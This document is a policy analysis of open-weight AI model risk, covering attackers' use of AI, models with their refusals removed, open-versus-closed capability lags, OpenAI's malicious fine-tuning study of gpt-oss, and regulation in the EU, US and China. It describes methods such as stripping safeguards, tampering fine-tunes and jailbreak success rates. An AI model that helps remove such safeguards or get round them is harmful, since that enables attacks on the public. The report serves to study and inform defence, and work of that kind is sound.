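By July 2026, the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which terrorists and other violent attackers used AI for practical help. It counted at least 11 AI tools across these cases and linked the cases to over 70 deaths. These totals don't separate open-weight from closed-weight models, or establish that the attackers would have failed without AI. None of the accounts considered here traces an attack to a modified open-weight model.

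NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. The claim is evidence of interest, but the person may have been boasting and may not have meant a modified open-weight model. In a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. The group tested 27 models in all and found that safeguards were patchy among closed-weight models too. A modified model is clearly more likely to comply with harmful requests, but that matters less when an attacker can get similar help from an ordinary chatbot.

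There is also no public case of anyone using a modified open-weight model to develop a biological weapon. The nearest case involved Claude, a closed-weight model. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that the users included several scientists and state-backed research groups. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also blocked people who used its models for cyberattacks and surveillance.

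CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) opens with the Claude case, which is a useful comparison because Claude is a closed-weight model. Skilled people tried to misuse it despite its safeguards, so keeping weights private doesn't eliminate the risk. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done either, and someone who loses a Claude account can still download another company's model.

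The comparison also explains why the public record contains so many closed-weight cases. Suppose a company notices one in five cases of serious misuse on its service, while investigators discover one in a hundred on private machines. If there were 100 cases of each, the record would contain 20 closed-weight cases and one open-weight case. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can tell from the record which kind of model people misuse more. Casper and colleagues regard the difficulty of tracking open-weight models after release as an obstacle to weighing their harms and benefits.

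### Counting modified models

Because harm is hard to observe, people often cite the number of altered models instead. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The law firm Akerman reports that the maker of one tool for removing safeguards says people have used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

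These figures are good evidence that models that never refuse are widely available. A person who wants one doesn't need the skill to make it, and the number on offer has grown about tenfold since 2024. But the number of models is a poor guide to how much harm they do, for several reasons.

- Several entries can be versions of one original model in different sizes or file formats, so 6,500 entries don't represent 6,500 separate capabilities.
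- Many altered models are small or old, and may be less useful to a criminal than an ordinary chatbot with its safeguards in place.
- One person can download the same model many times, and automated systems download models too.
- A single capable model in the hands of one gang could do more damage than thousands that nobody uses for crime.
- The count excludes models that people alter and keep to themselves, which may include the most dangerous ones.

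The tags are also a poor match for the best-documented harm, child abuse material. They mostly describe the removal of refusals, whereas many of the models used to make this material were trained to reproduce a particular person's appearance or a particular kind of image. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* cites a finding that the public site Hugging Face hosted thousands of models of real people made without their consent, many clearly intended for sexual images. The intended use of these models is much easier to infer than that of a language model that has only had its refusals removed.

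People want altered language models for many reasons. NPR reported that some users of X said they had made pornography with them, and that a member of a cybercrime forum had recommended a tool for removing safeguards to someone planning scam calls. Security researchers also use altered models, and police can use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Other users object to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. Nobody knows how large each group is, because the models run on private machines.

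Hugging Face faces the same uncertainty when it decides what to remove. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests may not have been designed for either purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that in October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the person who modified it had advertised for offensive hacking. Similar models remained on the site, including others by the same person. The cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward told him that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from offering the modified models to everyone.

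### How far open-weight models trail closed-weight ones

The harm a release adds also depends on what attackers could already use. One way to estimate this is to measure the time between the release of a new open-weight model and that of the most recent closed-weight model that performs about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

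AISI compared the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on long attacks against simulated networks.

| Open-weight model | Type of test | Comparison with closed-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
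| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

A second government laboratory, CAISI, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). But it matched the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The lag therefore varies with the subject, and an estimate for hacking doesn't apply to biology. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

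In July, AISI couldn't say whether open-weight developers would match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since matched it, with lags close to the short end of AISI's range.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Comparing scores alone would miss this added risk, because an attacker who can afford twice as many attempts can make up for some lack of skill.

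A short lag can support either side of the argument about marginal risk. If closed-weight models could do the same things four months earlier, an open release adds little that is new. But it makes the ability available without monitoring, which can matter more than the ability itself. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. For many attackers, the practical alternative to GLM-5.3 was therefore a closed-weight model that would refuse, or an older open-weight model.

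The lag is also roughly Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time defenders have to prepare. When it shrinks from ten months to four, a security team has six months less to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. This matters most for organisations such as hospitals and utilities, which can take months to install a fix.

### The weakest-model problem

A rough formula connects these points:

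added harm ≈ (*H*₁ − *H*₀) × *T*.

- ***H*₁** = the harm per month once attackers have the new open-weight model.
- ***H*₀** = the harm per month if they had to rely on the best alternative.
- ***T*** = the number of months before an equally useful open-weight model would have appeared anyway.

Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into this formula, but it shows why hardening one model may achieve little. If an equally capable unhardened model is already available, attackers will use that one, so *H*₁ equals *H*₀ and hardening prevents no harm, however well it works. This is often called the weakest-model problem, because what attackers can do depends on the least protected of the capable models.

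In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did slightly better than the filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker put off by the filter could have downloaded DeepSeek's model instead. Lawfare argues more generally that capable open-weight models have made it futile to restrict individual models.

The reply is that this reasoning fails for the most capable open-weight model, because there is no equally capable one to switch to. Each new leader raises the level of capability that anyone can download. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. GLM-5.3 then raised the level for hacking in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro raised it again in November. If every developer cites existing models as a reason not to harden its own, the level rises with each release and nobody is responsible for it.

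The abuse figures provide some real-world support for this reply. Before 2025, offenders already had plenty of open-weight image models, so hardening one more would have made little difference. But they had nothing comparable for video, and analysts found only 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024. So the developers of the first good open-weight video models couldn't have argued that equivalent tools were already available.

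In hacking, however, the lead passed to another model within two or three months, so *T* was short. Perfectly hardening GLM-5.3 alone would have gained about that much time. If the developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had both hardened their models, the delay would have lasted until a third developer caught up without hardening its own. The value of hardening one leading model therefore depends heavily on whether the next few developers harden theirs. Even if every new model were hardened, people could still use the best unhardened model already in circulation.

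Which model counts as "most capable" also depends on the subject and on the size of model a person can run. A model that is unremarkable at hacking may be the best available at biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for an ordinary computer, so someone with a laptop is limited to smaller models. A new small model could increase what that person can do, even if it scores well below the most capable models overall. A developer that invokes the weakest-model problem should therefore name an available model that is about as capable in the relevant subject, no harder to run and no better protected.

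### The data that would settle the question

Much of the missing evidence could come from organisations that already handle these cases. Police could record which models they find on seized computers, whether someone had altered them, and what the suspect did with them. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that some abuse images carry hidden information about the model that made them. Offenders can remove this information, but the charity could still make a first estimate of how much material comes from each model by checking a fixed sample of images each month and publishing the results. It would also need to report how much its analysts searched, so that others could distinguish a rise in abuse from a rise in searching.

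Companies that host models could compare misuse rates between customers who run altered models and those who run the originals. This would miss people who use their own machines, but it would count incidents of misuse rather than model files. Hugging Face could group altered models by original and estimate how many different people download each one. Closed-weight developers could report how much serious misuse they detect, and investigators could check whether the people those developers ban turn to open-weight models.

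Controlled trials could measure how much of an advantage an altered model gives. Researchers would divide volunteers with similar skills into groups that use an altered open-weight model, a closed-weight model with its safeguards on, an older open-weight model, or only a search engine. Every group would attempt the same harmless tasks, which would require the same skills as real attacks. The difference between the altered-model group and the best of the other groups would estimate how much the altered model adds for people at the volunteers' skill level, but not how many such people want to cause harm.

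Finally, researchers could compare incident rates before and after major open-weight releases. The leading model has changed every few months, so they could check for a jump several times. They would need consistent records that begin well before each release, and a comparison with crimes in which AI is little help. If attacks rose after several releases and the comparison crimes did not, that would be strong evidence of added harm, even if nobody could trace any attack to a particular model.

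## What a developer can and cannot guarantee after release

Nobody yet collects the records that would show how much harm each release adds, so a developer has to decide whether to publish, and what to tell the public about safety, from what it knows about the model itself. It can make guarantees about the published file, because that file never changes, but not about what other people will do with their copies.

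| Possible promise | How far a developer can go | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The released version refuses certain requests at a stated rate | Can show it | Anyone can run the same test on the same file |
| The developer removed certain data before training | Can show it | It can publish its filtering records or open them to an auditor |
| The safeguards withstood certain kinds of tampering at a stated budget | Can show it | Outsiders can repeat the attacks |
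| A modified version could do no worse than a stated level of harm | Can only estimate it | A later attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did |
| The release adds little to existing risk | Can only estimate it | The answer depends on other models and on how people behave |
| The model will go on refusing | Cannot promise it | Anyone can fine-tune a copy |
| Filters will stay on | Cannot promise it | Whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter |
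| The developer can find every copy | Cannot promise it | People can keep copies offline |
| The developer can patch or recall a faulty model | Cannot promise it | People who hold copies can ignore the request |

Even the claims a developer can prove are narrow. A refusal rate covers only the requests tested, and a tampering result covers only the attacks tried, which is why *TamperBench* searched widely for more damaging attacks. Outsiders also can't tell from the weights which documents a developer left out of the training data, so a claim about that data is only as reliable as the records supporting it.

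### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most thorough public attempt to estimate what a modified model could do is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published on 5 August 2025 with the release of gpt-oss. Other developers had been reporting how often their released models refused harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers thought this was the wrong measure, because a determined attacker would modify the model first. So they modified the larger gpt-oss model themselves, training it to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a worrying level.

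The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is generous, since the upper part of that range would cover the original training of gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours and would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. The researchers also used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

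OpenAI researchers compared their modified version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed-weight model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, and they also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

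| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
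| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every time without hints | No comparison |

Training helped much more in biology than in hacking. The biology scores rose partly because the model stopped refusing, and partly because it knew more and could use a web browser. It answered written questions about biology very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level the released version reached without a browser.

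In hacking, the original model hadn't refused the tasks, and browsing rarely helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts against a copy of a program on a private machine, but probably not against a live system without someone noticing.

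The study also explains why people regard OpenAI's data filtering as ineffective. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed-weight model with similar general ability. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The models also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of two models that differed only in filtering. One upside, the researchers suggested, is that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

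OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, but would not substantially advance it. It says the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison with rival open-weight models probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because the researchers didn't give those models the same malicious training. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if one accepts OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3.

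### What a worst-case test can miss

The word "worst-case" describes what the testers were trying to find. A later attacker might do better for several reasons, some of which the OpenAI researchers list themselves:

- **Better data.** Their specialist training data was fairly small and had gaps. The hacking exercises, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software.
- **More knowledge.** They didn't put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, which might have raised the model's ability further.
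- **Better tools.** They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from systems that keep track of a long task and divide it among several agents.
- **Later methods.** Training techniques go on improving after a release, as Z.ai's gains from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggest.
- **Larger budgets.** A state could spend far more than the imagined attacker, and everyone else's money will go further as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a given amount of training halved every year, a $1 million attack would cost $125,000 after three years.

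All of these would make the estimate too low. But a high test score can exaggerate the danger, because most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and someone who wants to cause harm still has to do the laboratory work.

The risk that gpt-oss adds may fall over time, even if attackers learn to get more out of it, because they can now use stronger open-weight models instead. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. Sixteen months later, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had completed attacks on two of AISI's simulated networks. The judgement that gpt-oss adds little risk may therefore remain accurate even if the estimate of its capabilities becomes outdated. Like Tse and colleagues, however, the researchers worried that small increases in risk could add up over successive releases, so they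 recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

A developer can make an estimate like this more useful by stating its date, budget and methods, and by repeating the test on the published model as tools improve. If the new result is worse, the developer can't withdraw the model, but it can warn defenders and take the result into account before the next release.

By December 2026, at least one other developer, Thinking Machines, had run tests on its Inkling models that correspond to the refusal-removal part of OpenAI's study. But such tests were far from routine. Casper and colleagues, who surveyed documentation up to October 2025, knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release. Paskov and colleagues' review and the accounts of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro launch give little sign that the practice spread in 2026. Casper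 and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in ordinary tests.

A small developer may also lack the specialists and computing power to attack its own model properly. Government institutes or independent laboratories could do it instead, if they got the weights early enough for the results to affect the decision to release.

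### Staged release

Releasing a model in stages lets a developer observe some of the misuse it would otherwise have to estimate. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer offering fine-tuning as a service before publishing the weights would usually leave the training data unrestricted, to see how people misuse the model. Malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data. However, anyone who knows that the weights will be released in a few weeks has good reason to wait and fine-tune the model unobserved.

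Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of the ten popular model families they examined. Z.ai's later two-week delay for GLM-5.3 gave the company no lasting control over the model.

Researchers are also working on intermediate forms of access that would keep some control in the developer's hands:

- **Split deployment** means that users download most of the model while the developer keeps a few layers on its own servers. The developer can cut off a user by refusing to run the missing layers. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion of a small model, and nobody knows how much harder this is for a large one. The two parts also have to communicate for every fragment of text, which slows the model down.
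- **Hardware locking** ties the model to approved chips. It requires specialised, secure equipment that smaller organisations may not be able to afford.
- **Encrypted models** run only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user can't run the whole model independently. A hospital that wants to keep its records private, or a company that fears losing access, would lose part of the benefit of open weights.

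### Licences, provenance and hosting sites

A licence sets out what a developer permits. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, as Lawfare notes. This licence lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions, so Z.ai has no contractual grounds to object to a harmful use. A stricter licence would give a developer grounds to sue, or to ask a hosting site to delete an altered copy. But the developer would first have to identify the person responsible, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone who is already planning a crime.

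Restrictions on use can make a model less safe if they discourage honest people from testing it. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Researchers are more likely than criminals to obey these restrictions. A developer that restricts harmful uses should therefore make a clear exception for safety testing.

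Provenance methods help people work out where a model came from and how someone has changed it. One such method is a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the model. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, so a user can switch them off. Others are part of the weights and harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common modifications, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging, made watermarks undetectable.

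Investigators can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. This costs little for a single pair, but a full family tree requires a great many pairs. Comparing every one of the 6,500 altered models on Hugging Face with every other would take

6,500 × 6,499 ÷ 2 ≈ 21 million comparisons,

and the site receives new models every day. Checking each altered model against a short list of well-known originals would be much quicker. It would probably be enough to enforce a licence, although existing methods struggle with a model that someone has merged from several parents or trained on another model's answers.

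A third method, proof of training, would help support a developer's claim that it removed certain data. The developer would publish a cryptographic proof that it had trained the model in a certain way, for instance without a particular set of documents, and outsiders could check the proof without seeing the data. At present, this would take far too much computing for a large model. The proof would also cover only the original file, not copies that others had trained further.

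Hosting sites can use these tools to decide what to delete. Casper and colleagues write that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break their rules, because they host so many models with such different designs. Testing each one takes computing power, and testing what each could do after further tampering takes much more. A site could concentrate on altered copies of the most capable models and on models whose descriptions advertise a harmful purpose. People could still upload the deleted models to sites with looser rules.

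Licences, watermarks and controls on hosting sites work best on people who act in public. A company that sells a product can be identified and held to a licence, and its customers may ask where its model came from. These measures can do almost nothing about someone who downloads a model, changes it and tells nobody.

### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union's AI Act imposes the strongest binding duties on open-weight developers, although it doesn't expressly require them to harden a model or test modified versions. Anyone who has put a general-purpose model on the European market since August 2025 must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source developers from both kinds of documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, they must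 release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and basic information about it. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models. Developers of these models, open-weight or closed-weight, must carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing to include fine-tuning, but a developer probably can't properly assess the risks of an open-weight model without it, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it.

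The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, comes closer to calling for hardening. Under the code, safeguards should be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. People can still disagree about what counts as robust enough. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

The threshold may also miss important models. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b come to about

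2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations,

less than a third of the threshold. The total could be higher if it had to include other work, such as generating artificial training data. On this rough estimate, though, OpenAI carried out the best-known test of a modified open-weight model without the Act's systemic-risk rules necessarily applying to it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and their duties then cover only the modification. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute, and removing refusals usually takes less. A person who publishes an altered copy that never refuses will therefore rarely count as a provider, while the original developer is responsible for the original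 model. Criminal law and the rules for finished AI products can still apply to people downstream, but the Act may leave nobody with a provider's duties for the altered copy.

### What the law requires in the United States and China

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that sets up a voluntary review of the most advanced AI models. The government could examine their national security risks for up to a month before release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order also encourages developers to give "trusted partners" early access, and says it does not create any mandatory licensing of AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies still had to decide which models to cover, using classified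 tests.

The order apparently excludes open-weight models, as MacCarthy complained. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and that a draft federal law would temporarily override some state rules. California's law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the safeguards.

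The US government has more direct power over closed-weight models than over open-weight ones. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the next day. A similar licence requirement for Z.ai a week later would not have stopped people from using the copies they had saved.

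China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft covers large models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. The rules would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data". The comment period closed on 15 November.

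Despite these thresholds, the draft is lenient towards open weights. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for developers who open-source AI technology and said that technology already public is excluded. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting anything on it. A state-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website or app would not, although the US order to Anthropic treated such access as an export.

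The Chinese proposal would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The ministry did not explain in its answers how this would apply to a general-purpose model that can do both. Developers may therefore have a reason to remove hacking ability before publishing a model, as Moonshot did. But the ministry did not mention any duty to remove it or to test how easily someone could restore it.
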